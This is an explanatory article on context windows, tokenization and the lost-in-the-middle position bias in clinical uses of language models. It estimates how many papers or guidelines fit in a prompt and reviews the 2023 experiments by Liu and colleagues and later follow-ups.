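# Context windows and the lost-in-the-middle effect in clinical use of language models

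## Tokens, context windows and position in a prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should follow, one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, usually counting both the prompt and the answer. Medical documents can easily reach this limit, because a systematic review may draw on dozens of trial reports, and someone with a chronic disease can accumulate decades of notes, prescriptions and laboratory results.

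A model may not use all the text that fits in its context window. In 2023, researchers found that several models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end, so a plot of accuracy against position was U-shaped. This lost-in-the-middle effect is a form of position bias, which is any change in accuracy caused by moving the same information to a different place in the prompt.

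### How text becomes tokens

Before a model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In byte pair encoding, a common way to build that vocabulary, developers start with single characters, merge the pair that appears most often in a large body of text, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 75 English words per 100 tokens, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80. Tokenizers differ between models, so a token count from one model is only an estimate for another.

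Clinical vocabulary can do much worse than the rule of thumb. Selvadurai, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *MedEIR*, ran medical phrases through the tokenizer of Jina, a general-purpose model for searching text. The six words "myocardial infarction necessitates immediate thrombolytic therapy" came out as sixteen tokens:

| Word | Tokens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| myocardial | my, oca, rdial | 3 |
| infarction | in, far, ction | 3 |
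| necessitates | nec, ess, itate, s | 4 |
| immediate | immediate | 1 |
| thrombolytic | th, rom, bol, ytic | 4 |
| therapy | therapy | 1 |

Only "immediate" and "therapy" remained single tokens. Drug names also break up, because they are coined words that rarely appear in ordinary text. Ibuprofen took four tokens and acetaminophen took five. When the researchers added medical terms to the vocabulary, the sentence shrank to eight tokens.

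That sentence is an extreme case, and the tokenizer belongs to a search model. Running medical prose needs far fewer extra tokens, since most words in a medical abstract are ordinary English. *Evaluation of LLMs in Medical Text Summarization* (Balde, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared news articles with abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Under the tokenizer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, a word averaged 1.07 tokens in the news and 1.21 in the abstracts. For the older Llama 2, which has about a quarter of the vocabulary, the figures were 1.23 and 1.45. Even Llama 3.1 splits cholesterol into "cho", "le" and "sterol", but across the four tokenizers tested, the abstracts averaged only 13 to 20 per cent more tokens per word than the news.

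Laboratory tables take more tokens, partly because of how tokenizers split numbers. Qwen models and early versions of Llama give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), whereas newer Llama versions have a single token for each number of up to three digits. Measurements in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) show that two Claude models also group digits in threes and use one more token for the space before the number. A platelet count of 245, with its leading space, therefore takes two tokens in those Claude models and four in Qwen2.5.

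The layout of data also affects how many tokens it takes up. *JTON* (2026), a proposal for a compact data format, gives token counts for a table of 100 staff records with four columns. In JSON, a common format for exchanging data, the table took 3,342 tokens when spaced out for human readers and 1,742 with the spaces removed. A bare grid held the same data in 1,109 tokens. JSON repeats every column name, in quotation marks, on every row. Laboratory exports have much the same structure, repeating test name, value, unit and time on each line, so a similar saving is likely.

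### What shares the window

Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that standing instructions, earlier messages, attached documents and images, descriptions of any tools the model can use, and the answer itself all count toward the context window. In thinking mode, where the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers, that reasoning counts too, even if the user never sees it. OpenAI gives the example of a GPT-4o model from 2024 with a window of 128,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 16,384. Reserving room for the longest possible answer leaves about 111,600 tokens for everything else.

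What happens when text exceeds the context window depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's interface for programmers returns an error if the input alone is too long. If the input fits but the answer reaches the limit, newer Claude models stop writing at that point. Software can also truncate the input, which means cutting text so that the rest fits. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for programmers, lists two settings. By default an oversized request fails, and under the setting "auto" the software drops items from the beginning of the conversation.

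Software can also summarise earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit. Anthropic's chat application does this, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, and OpenAI offers programmers a similar service that replaces earlier context with a shorter item that people cannot read. If a clinician pastes in a discharge summary and then asks questions for an hour, the most important document is at the start of the conversation, where "auto" truncation begins cutting. The clinician would notice a refusal but may not notice that the record has been shortened, and if the condensed version is unreadable, they cannot check whether it still includes a drug allergy.

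Retrieval avoids much of the problem by selecting passages that seem relevant to the question and giving the model only those. Anthropic's chat application does this for its "projects", which are collections of files that users assemble on a topic. Full-context prompting instead places all available documents in the prompt, up to the limit of the window. Retrieval can handle a far larger archive, but the model never receives a passage that the search step misses.

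### Attention, and why length is expensive

Inside the model, tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Each token has a list of numbers that represents it. To update the list for one token, the model scores how relevant every earlier token is, along with the token itself, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of information from all of those tokens. For token *j* with score *s*, the weight is

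w(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although its own score has not changed. Irrelevant text that scores high enough can dilute relevant text in the same way. A real model repeats this calculation many times in parallel and over many layers, and training can teach it to score the relevant token far above the rest, so dilution makes errors more likely but not certain.

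The same arithmetic explains why long prompts need so much computation. A prompt of *n* tokens has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to score, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the comparisons. Each time the model runs the calculation, a prompt of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons and a prompt of a million tokens needs about 500 billion, which is some 60,000 times the work for 244 times the length. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, and engineers have found many shortcuts, but long prompts are still slower.

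Tokens also take up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for each one while it writes. A hospital that runs a model on its own hardware may therefore be unable to use the full advertised window. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama with a nominal window of 128,000 tokens. Pator had to cap the window at 32,000 tokens to fit the model and its stored results into the 48 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics card.

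### From 512 tokens to a million

Context windows used to be far smaller. Before chat models, researchers who worked with clinical text mostly used encoders like BERT, a 2018 Google model that classifies or labels text. These could typically take 512 tokens, or about 380 words. Polisetty and Godavarthi (2026), in *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, point out that a cut at 512 tokens can remove the evidence that shows which of two events in a patient's history came first. To work within the limit, researchers on an adverse drug event project, described in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, either split each note into chunks or kept only the 10 to 100 words on each side of a drug's name.

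Two later encoders, Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird, raised the limit to 4,096 tokens by computing attention for only some pairs of tokens. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had the same limit, which was still too small for many records. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision* gave Llama 2 one sentence at a time because a prompt containing whole clinical notes would often have been too long.

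In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested clinical decision-making by asking models to diagnose 2,400 real emergency patients with abdominal pain from their records. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The terms of use for the records prohibited sending them to outside companies, so the team used Llama 2 and models derived from it. These models all had a context window of 4,096 tokens, which the researchers estimated at about 2,400 words, though OpenAI's rule of thumb would give about 3,000. The relevant information for one patient averaged 2,080 tokens, but the longest case had 15,023, nearly four times the window.

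In one version of the test, the model received all the information at once. The researchers left out radiology reports on other parts of the body to save space. If a case was still too long, they had the model summarise each remaining report separately, and then all the imaging together. If that was not enough, they deleted words from the final summary until 25 tokens were free for the diagnosis. In the other version, the model began with the patient's history and requested examinations and tests step by step. As the conversation approached the limit, the researchers replaced each result with a summary. When there was nothing left to summarise, they forced the model to give a diagnosis and treatment plan based on the information it had.

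Few of these cases would be too long for a current model. The 2024 version of GPT-4o could have held the longest one eight times over, and several models now have windows of a million tokens or more. But a whole chart can still be too long. Pator cites earlier work in which a single patient's record, in the JSON-based format that hospitals use to exchange data, exceeded 800,000 lines. Even simulated patients' prescription lists could overflow a 32,000-token window in raw JSON, so Pator had to drop older entries. Three more compact formats allowed every patient's full medication history to fit.

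### Three kinds of loss

When a model gets a question about a long record wrong, the evidence may not have fitted in the context window. The software may have cut it, or a summary may have left it out. A larger window, a more compact format or better retrieval can help, but rearranging the prompt won't restore missing evidence. In the tests by Hager and colleagues, this loss was modest on average. Without the summaries, mean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, though for diverticulitis it fell by 2.7 to 4.7.

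Accuracy can also decline as a prompt gets longer, even when all the evidence is present. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. A model's effective context is the prompt length up to which it still performs a specified task at a specified level, and it may be much shorter than the context window. In a possible example of this decline, Hager and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat identified cholecystitis 18.5 percentage points more often when given only the history and radiology reports than when given the complete set of results. However, removing the other results changed the prompt's content as well as its length, and some of those results may have been misleading in themselves. A cleaner test would keep the evidence fixed and add irrelevant text.

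Hager and colleagues put the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order, always after the patient's history. Although the information was the same each time, the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis varied by as much as 18 points. The best order differed between diseases and between models, so the result does not identify a single best position in the prompt. The experiment was also poorly suited to finding one, because it used only three large blocks of information, and moving one block moves the others.

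Researchers have more controlled ways to study position. A needle test hides a known fact at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model for it. The fact is often unrelated to the surrounding text, which can make it easy to spot, so a model that passes may still struggle with evidence scattered through a chart. Other experiments use a set of documents in which only one, the gold document, contains the answer. The rest are called distractors. The experimenter moves the gold document and keeps everything else the same. A model shows primacy when it makes better use of information at the start of the prompt, and recency when it makes better use of information at the end. The position gap is accuracy at the best tested position minus accuracy at the worst.

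An invented example separates the effects of distractors, position and truncation. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly when it has the gold document alone. With nineteen distractors added, it answers 80 correctly with the gold document first, 65 with it tenth and 78 with it last. Moving the gold document from tenth place to first would close the 15-point position gap, but would not recover the other 10 points lost by adding the distractors. If the window had room for only fifteen documents and the software dropped the first five, a gold document at the front would be removed, and the model would have to answer from what it learned in training.

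## How many clinical papers fit in a context window

The number of documents that fit in one prompt depends on their length and on how much room everything else needs. Call the context window *W*, the instructions and question *I*, the reasoning and answer *A*, and the mean length of a document *d*, all in tokens. The number that fits is

N = (W − I − A) / d, rounded down

A clinician with a 128,000-token window might reserve 1,000 tokens for the instructions and question and 7,000 for the reasoning and answer, leaving 120,000 for papers. If papers average 5,675 tokens each, 21 would fit. With the same amount reserved, a million-token window would leave 992,000 tokens, enough for 174 papers.

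Thinking mode can require a much larger reserve for output. If we reserve 128,000 tokens for the model's reasoning and answer, the million-token window holds 153 papers instead of 174, and the 128,000-token window holds none.

### Current limits

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens and a maximum answer of 128,000 tokens for all four of the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a slightly larger window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with input limited to 922,000. OpenAI released a successor in November 2026. The software directory TrustList gives the same limits for it in *GPT-6.2 Astra* and for a cheaper model in *GPT-6.2 Sol*.

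The last column below gives the formula's result for papers of 5,675 tokens, again with 8,000 tokens in reserve. The table includes two older models for comparison.

| Model | Context window | Separate input limit | Longest answer | Papers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | none listed | 128,000 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | none listed | 128,000 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 922,000 | 128,000 | 162 |
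| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,050,000 | 922,000 | 128,000 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | none listed | 32,000 | 33 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 128,000 | none listed | 16,384 | 21 |

The OpenAI models have the larger window but hold fewer papers. Their input limit equals the window minus the longest possible answer, so a user who wants a short answer can't use the leftover space for documents. The formula alone would give 183 papers, but for a model with a separate input limit *M*, the count also cannot exceed (M − I) / d, which is 162 here. The comparison is approximate because the two companies use different tokenizers.

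### How long papers are

The figure of 5,675 tokens comes from Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*. They collected 37 English-language articles from official and practice exams in which French medical students appraise a research article. Most are clinical studies from peer-reviewed journals, published between 2007 and 2023. The researchers extracted the text without the figures and counted tokens with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. The shortest article had 2,747 tokens and the longest 8,332.

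With that much variation, a count based on the mean is risky. Twenty-one average papers leave only 825 of the 120,000 tokens free, so a random batch of 21 has only slightly better than an even chance of fitting. Fourteen papers would fit even if they were all as long as the longest one. All 37 papers total about 210,000 tokens, which is about a fifth of a million-token window but slightly more than Claude Opus 4.1's 200,000-token window.

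Articles in other collections are longer, perhaps because exam setters prefer short, tidy ones. For *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning*, Choi, Asif and colleagues (2025) assembled 121,489 biomedical articles from the open-access publisher MDPI as training material. By a rough estimate, the clinical medicine articles in that collection average 6,500 tokens and the cancer articles 8,900. Basic science papers can be longer still. Four genome-editing papers from a question-answering experiment totaled 48,557 tokens, or about 12,100 each.

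| Document | Tokens each | Fit in 128,000 | Fit in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, CareMedEval | 1,019 | 117 | 973 |
| Trial abstract plus results section | 3,581 | 33 | 277 |
| Article, CareMedEval | 5,675 | 21 | 174 |
| Article, clinical medicine | about 6,500 | 18 | 152 |
| Article, cancer | about 8,900 | 13 | 111 |
| Genome-editing paper | about 12,100 | 9 | 81 |

The full reports for a systematic review of 50 cancer trials would take about 445,000 tokens, which is too many for a 128,000-token window but less than half of a million-token one. The literature search is a bigger problem. If it returned 5,000 abstracts of CareMedEval length, reading them all would take six prompts even with the million-token window. The whole MDPI collection would take about 700 prompts at 174 articles each. Choi and colleagues point out that new material can exhaust even the two-million-token window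 of Google's Gemini 1.5, the largest they knew of.

The abstracts in CareMedEval are surprisingly long. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 1,019 tokens is about 760 words, whereas medical journals commonly cap abstracts at 250 to 350. The files may include author lists or other material from the first page. At the 1.21 tokens per word that Balde and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1, a 350-word abstract would take about 424 tokens, so 283 such abstracts would fit in the smaller window and more than 2,300 in the larger.

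### What counts as the paper

The token count for the CareMedEval articles, by contrast, looks low. Bonzi and colleagues estimate that the PDF versions average ten pages, 5,400 words and 36,000 characters, which would mean barely more than one token per word, or more than six characters per token. At the Llama 3.1 rate, 5,400 words would take about 6,500 tokens, and by OpenAI's rule of thumb they would take 7,200. The researchers corrected the extracted text by hand, so the version they counted may have been shorter than the PDF. For anyone uploading the PDF, 7,200 tokens is probably the better estimate, and it reduces the number of papers that fit from 21 and 174 to 16 and 137.

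The choice of tokenizer can shift the counts by a similar amount. Llama 2's tokenizer produced 1.45 tokens per word for medical abstracts, so the same 5,400 words would take about 7,800 tokens. At that rate, 15 papers of this length would fit in 128,000 tokens and 126 in a million, compared with 18 and 151 using Llama 3.1's tokenizer.

References are the easiest part to remove. They consist largely of surnames, abbreviated journal titles and page numbers, which tokenizers split into many tokens. If a cancer paper of 8,900 tokens includes 40 references at 60 tokens each, deleting the list saves 2,400 tokens and raises the number of papers that fit in the smaller window from 13 to 18. Little is lost if the question is about a trial's results, but the list is needed if the question is where a claim came from.

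Tables are harder to cut because they often hold the numbers a reviewer wants. A more compact format can save much of the space. In the JTON measurements, JSON with extra whitespace took three times as many tokens as a bare grid. Two or three large tables in that JSON format could take more tokens than the rest of the article.

A paper's supplement can be longer than the paper itself, and it is often the only place where trial protocols, statistical analysis plans and full lists of adverse events appear. The CareMedEval articles average about 570 tokens a page, so a 30-page supplement at the same density would add about 17,000 tokens, three times the length of the article. Five papers with supplements of that size would fit in the smaller window and 43 in the larger.

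The articles have about three figures each, and a survival curve or forest plot may contain information that the text never repeats. Software that extracts only text will drop that information. The alternative is to send each page as an image, which current Claude and GPT models accept. The number of tokens per image depends on the model and the resolution. At an assumed 1,500 tokens a page, a ten-page article would take 15,000 tokens, so eight articles would fit in 128,000 tokens and 66 in a million. With both the text and the images, five would fit in 128,000 tokens and 47 in a million. A reviewer who needs only one survival curve can avoid most of the image tokens by sending the paper's text and an image of the page with the curve.

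### A library of 627 guidelines with room for six

Clinical guidelines are longer than papers, and a patient with several conditions may need several of them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text chat and plans their care over several visits. The researchers gave AMIE a library of 627 documents. Of these, 527 were guidance from NICE, which issues recommendations for health and social care in England, and 100 came from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians. The library came to 10.5 million tokens, more than five times the two-million-token window that the researchers give for Gemini, the model family behind AMIE.

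The system therefore had to select which guidelines to include. Before any consultation, a model wrote a short abstract of each guideline, emphasising the patients, symptoms, tests and treatments it covered. For each case, AMIE generated up to five search queries. A separate program converted the queries and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranked the guidelines by how closely their abstracts matched the queries. The system then put the full text of the best matches into the prompt. This combines retrieval with full-context prompting. Because the search step selects whole documents, it cannot separate a recommendation from an exception two pages later.

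The researchers could have filled most of the two million tokens with guidelines, but they chose a budget of 256,000 after testing several sizes on 20 practice cases with three visits each. Another Gemini model compared AMIE's plans with human-written plans on nine points, such as safety and follow-up. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), plans improved as the budget grew, up to a point that depended on how the system reasoned. At 256,000 tokens, the search step found more than 90 per cent of the guidelines that the case writers had marked as relevant. The plans were better than when AMIE received only those marked guidelines, so some of the additional documents seem to have been useful.

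The judging model chose AMIE's plans over the human ones 75 to 95 per cent of the time. These win rates are hard to trust because, as the researchers warn, such judges tend to favour machine-written and longer text. The bias matters less when comparing two budgets, because a machine wrote both sets of plans.

Speed was also a constraint, because a patient was waiting in the chat and the team aimed to respond within about a minute. Writing one plan took about 50 seconds with 256,000 tokens of guidelines and 30 seconds without any. To save time, the system drafted four plans without the guidelines while the search was still running, then merged them in a final step with the guidelines. The whole process still took around 80 seconds.

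The 256,000 tokens held six guidelines on average, far fewer than the 15 that the formula gives when 256,000 is divided by the mean length across the library, about 16,700 tokens (10.5 million / 627).

Part of the explanation is that NICE documents average 13,000 tokens and BMJ documents 36,000. NICE supplies 84 per cent of the library, so its shorter documents keep the mean length low. But the system took the next-best match from each source in turn until it reached the limit, so about half of its selections were long BMJ documents. Five pairs, at 49,000 tokens each, use 245,000 tokens. The remaining 11,000 are too few for another average document from either source, so the expected total is ten guidelines.

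That still leaves a gap between ten documents and six. Six documents that filled the 256,000-token budget would average nearly 43,000 tokens, but the longest NICE document in the library has 36,000. Three from each source could fill the budget only if nearly all of them were close to the maximum length for their source. The search may well favour long guidelines, since common diseases with many treatments tend to have them, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The budget may also have included other text, or the system may often have stopped well short of it. A developer who planned around the library's mean document length would have expected two and a half times as many guidelines as the system read. It is safer to run the selection step on some real cases and count the tokens in the documents it picks.

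AMIE performed well with the small selection. In a blinded trial with patient actors, specialists compared it with 21 primary care doctors who had access to the same library. They judged that AMIE's treatment recommendations followed the guidelines in 93 per cent of second visits and 97 per cent of third visits, against 75 and 79 per cent for the doctors. The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the long prompt. The doctors also practised in Canada and India and may not have used these British guidelines in their daily work.

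Even with a current model, users would still have to choose which guidelines to include. With 8,000 tokens reserved, a million-token window would hold about 59 guidelines of average length, less than a tenth of the library. If it held only BMJ documents, the number would fall to 27.

### Why the usable limit is often lower

Local hardware can lower the limit far below what a model supports. In 2026, a project on selecting studies for reviews capped models with 128,000-token windows at 16,384 tokens because it lacked the hardware for more. With 8,000 tokens reserved, that leaves room for one CareMedEval article or eight abstracts. Pator's cap of 32,000 tokens on a single graphics card would leave room for four such articles.

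The memory needed can be worked out from a model's design. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, one token takes

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or about a third of a megabyte. A 5,675-token paper therefore needs about 1.9 gigabytes, and 21 papers need 39. The model itself takes up another 35 gigabytes even if engineers compress it to half a byte per parameter. A 48-gigabyte card would then have 13 gigabytes left, enough for about 40,000 tokens, which is not far above Pator's cap. Storing the numbers less precisely would stretch the memory further, possibly at some cost in accuracy.

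Users of commercial models don't have to buy the hardware, but they may pay more for long prompts. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. TrustList reports the same threshold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which normally costs $8 per million input tokens, and the higher rate applies to the entire request. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, a prompt with 47 CareMedEval articles would cost $2.14, not counting the answer. A 48th article would take it over the threshold and raise the cost to $4.37. Filling the input limit with 162 articles would cost $14.73.

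Those costs recur with each question the clinician asks if the software resends every paper. OpenAI charges much less for text that its system has recently processed and stored, but charges more when it first stores the text. At the lower rate, resending the 162 articles would cost about 74 cents. A team that wants the same ten facts from every trial may still find that sending the papers in small batches is cheaper and makes the answers easier to check.

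In chat applications that use retrieval, as Anthropic's does for its projects, a user can upload many more papers than the window would hold. The model reads only the passages that a search step returns, so the document-count formula no longer describes what it reads. This may work well for a question like "What dose did the Danish trial use?", because the answer is probably in one passage. It is much less suited to "How many of these 300 trials reported liver damage?", because a correct count depends on every paper. If the search returns passages from only 20 of them, the model may give a confident total that leaves out the other 280.

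## The 2023 experiments that found the middle was neglected

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models use a document equally well wherever it sits in the prompt. They posted a first draft in July 2023, and a journal published the final version in February 2024. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers were still using their questions and method in late 2026.

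### One gold document among twenty

Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions from real Google searches, for which annotators had marked the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. For each question, they took a short passage from the marked paragraph as the gold document. They then used a search program to find 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were the Wikipedia passages that seemed most relevant to the question but contained none of the accepted answers. For "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the gold document came from the list of physics laureates. One distractor, from an article about Asian American scientists, described a later physics prize, so a model could not find the answer by only matching the words of the question.

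The prompt started with an instruction to answer using only the search results provided, some of which might be irrelevant. The numbered passages came next, and the question came last. With 20 passages, the researchers put the gold document in 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th place in turn and kept the distractors in the same order. An answer counted as correct if it included any of the accepted answers. The researchers also asked each question with the gold document alone, and again with no documents, when the model had only what it learned in training.

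GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI and Claude-1.3 from Anthropic were commercial models, while LongChat-13B and MPT-30B-Instruct were open models. The table gives the accuracy of all four models, in per cent, with 20 passages and in the two comparison conditions.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
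| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |

The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell 22 points, from 75.8 per cent when the document containing the answer came first to 53.8 per cent when it came tenth, then recovered to 63.2 per cent when it came last. The resulting U-shaped curve is lopsided because the advantage of coming first was much larger than that of coming last. Psychologists have long observed a similar curve in people, who tend to remember the first and last items of a list best.

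With the gold document in the worst position, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 2.3 points lower than with no documents. With 2,655 questions, each percentage has a standard error of about one point, so chance could explain a difference that small. But a version of the model with a longer window scored 50.5 per cent with the gold document tenth of 30, against 56.0 per cent with no documents, and chance is a much less likely explanation for that gap.

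Even so, the model may have made some use of a gold document in the middle. The instruction to rely only on the search results may have stopped it from giving answers it had learned in training, and the distractors may have misled it. A prompt with the distractors but no gold document would help separate these possibilities. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) included that control in *Mixing Matters*, which reused the ten-passage data. Their main transformer, a small open model, got about 9 per cent right with only the distractors and 64 per cent with only the gold document, but no distractors-only figure exists for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

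The other three models scored higher with documents than without them at every position, by at least 7.6 points for Claude-1.3, 17.5 for LongChat-13B and 20.3 for MPT-30B-Instruct. GPT-3.5-Turbo could fall below its no-document score partly because that score was so high.

For some models, adding distractors lowered accuracy more than moving the gold document did. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 81.9 per cent with the gold document alone but only 56.3 per cent with it in the best of the five positions, so distractors lowered its accuracy by at least 25.6 points on this test. The gap between its best and worst positions was 4.5 points. Claude-1.3 lost 16 points in the same comparison and had a position gap of 4.2. Position mattered more for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which lost 12.5 points at its best position and another 22 between its best and worst. LongChat-13B also had a large position gap, of 16.1 points,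 but its curve was hardly U-shaped, since accuracy fell as far as the 15th position and recovered by only 2.5 points at the end.

### Ten, twenty and thirty passages

Longer prompts lowered accuracy mainly in the middle, at least for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are the results for the version with a window of about 16,000 tokens, which could take all three prompt lengths:

| Passages | Gold 1st | Gold 10th | Gold last |
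|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 50.5 | 63.7 |

Tripling the number of passages lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the gold document came first, by 12 points when it came tenth, and not at all when it came last. With the gold document in tenth place, the text before it should have been the same at every length, since the researchers listed the distractors in the order the search program ranked them. The added passages increased the amount of text between the gold document and the question.

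In the July 2023 draft, Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over the positions they tested and concluded that performance falls substantially as prompts grow. The abstract of the final version omits that claim. The average exaggerates the effect of length because two of the three positions tested with 10 passages were at the ends of the list, where models tend to do best, compared with only two of the seven tested with 30. The results for MPT-30B-Instruct are better evidence of a general decline. Between 10 and 30 passages, its accuracy fell by 8.6 points with the gold document first and 5.6 with it last.

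### Looking up random strings

A wrong answer about a Nobel Prize could mean that the model never located the right passage, or that it located the passage and misunderstood it. Liu and colleagues designed a second task that removed almost all need for understanding. They gave the model 75, 140 or 300 key-value pairs in JSON format, in which every key and value was a random string of 32 letters and digits. The prompt ended with one of the keys, and the model had to return its value. The team moved the matching pair to different places in the list and ran 500 examples at each list length.

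Random strings have no meaning to misread, and the model cannot have learned the answer in training and has almost no chance of guessing it. If accuracy still depends on position, part of the problem is finding and copying a matching string.

Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. The other models did worse, especially with 140 or 300 pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct were least accurate when the right pair was in the middle. With 300 pairs, the longer-window version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent at its worst position. When the list had 140 pairs and the right one came first, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the value instead of giving the value. An accuracy score would record that as a failure at the start of the prompt, though it is weak evidence about whether the model could find the pair.

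Claude-1.3 could evidently find an exact match anywhere in the list, yet it lost at least 16 points when distractors surrounded the gold document. It probably had trouble working out which of several related passages answered the question. Searching clinical records requires both skills. Looking up a potassium result by its date is close to the key-value task, whereas learning why a patient stopped taking a drug may mean choosing between several notes that mention it.

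### Longer windows, other designs and extra training

OpenAI offered GPT-3.5-Turbo with a window of about 4,000 or 16,000 tokens, and Anthropic offered Claude-1.3 with 8,000 or 100,000. When a prompt fitted both versions of a model, their accuracy never differed by more than 0.3 points. The larger window allowed more text but did not help the model use text that already fitted in the smaller one. The scores are so close that each pair may have been almost the same model with a different limit. If so, the result doesn't show whether more training on long documents would help.

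The design of the model made more difference. In MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In an encoder-decoder model, an encoder processes the whole prompt, letting each token also draw on later ones, and a separate decoder then writes the answer. Liu and colleagues tested two such models, Flan-UL2 and Flan-T5-XXL. Flan-UL2 was trained on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. With 10 passages, the prompts fitted within that length and its position gap was just 1.9 points. With 20 or 30 passages, the prompts exceeded that length and the U-shaped curve appeared. Flan-T5-XXL also lost more in the middle as prompts grew, but its training length was only 512 tokens, so even 10 passages were too many. The evidence for steady performance within the training length therefore comes from one model.

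MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve even before instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. This tuning was another possible cause of the curve because the examples often put the instruction first, which might teach the model to favour the start of a prompt. The model's position gap was nearly 10 points before tuning and around 4 afterwards.

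With Llama 2, the curve depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter models showed almost only recency, while those with 13 and 70 billion parameters also showed primacy. Further training reduced the 13-billion model's gap from 20 points to 10, but the same kind of training barely changed the largest model's curve. The team also tested GPT-4, but on only 500 questions because the full set of experiments would have cost more than $6,000. GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but still did worst when the answer was in the middle.

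Some simpler explanations did not account for the U-shaped pattern in accuracy. Search engines usually list the best result first, so a model might have learned to rely more on the first passages. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, accuracy fell slightly at the start and rose slightly elsewhere, but the U shape remained. It also remained when they used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, which raised accuracy overall, and when they kept only questions with one clear answer.

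### Repeating the question

When the question comes last, a model without an encoder has to process every passage before it reaches the question. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the documents. This nearly eliminated errors in the key-value task. The longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had scored as low as 45.6 per cent with 300 pairs, now scored 100 per cent.

The same change barely affected accuracy on the Wikipedia questions, raising it slightly when the gold document was first and lowering it slightly at other positions. A model that has the key in advance may be able to mark the matching string when it reaches it, but having the question in advance may help less if the hard part is judging which passage answers it. This could explain both results, but the experiment did not test it.

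Later studies mostly fit the same pattern. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, put the question before and after the passage for five models and three sets of reading questions, and found no significant gain. On one set, also drawn from Google searches, GPT-4o-mini went from 68 to 69 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 from 73 to 72. In the study by Behera and colleagues, repeating the question made one state-space model score 10 points higher with the gold document at the start than in the middle, where before it had scored no higher. A state-space model carries earlier text forward in a compressed running state instead of using attention.

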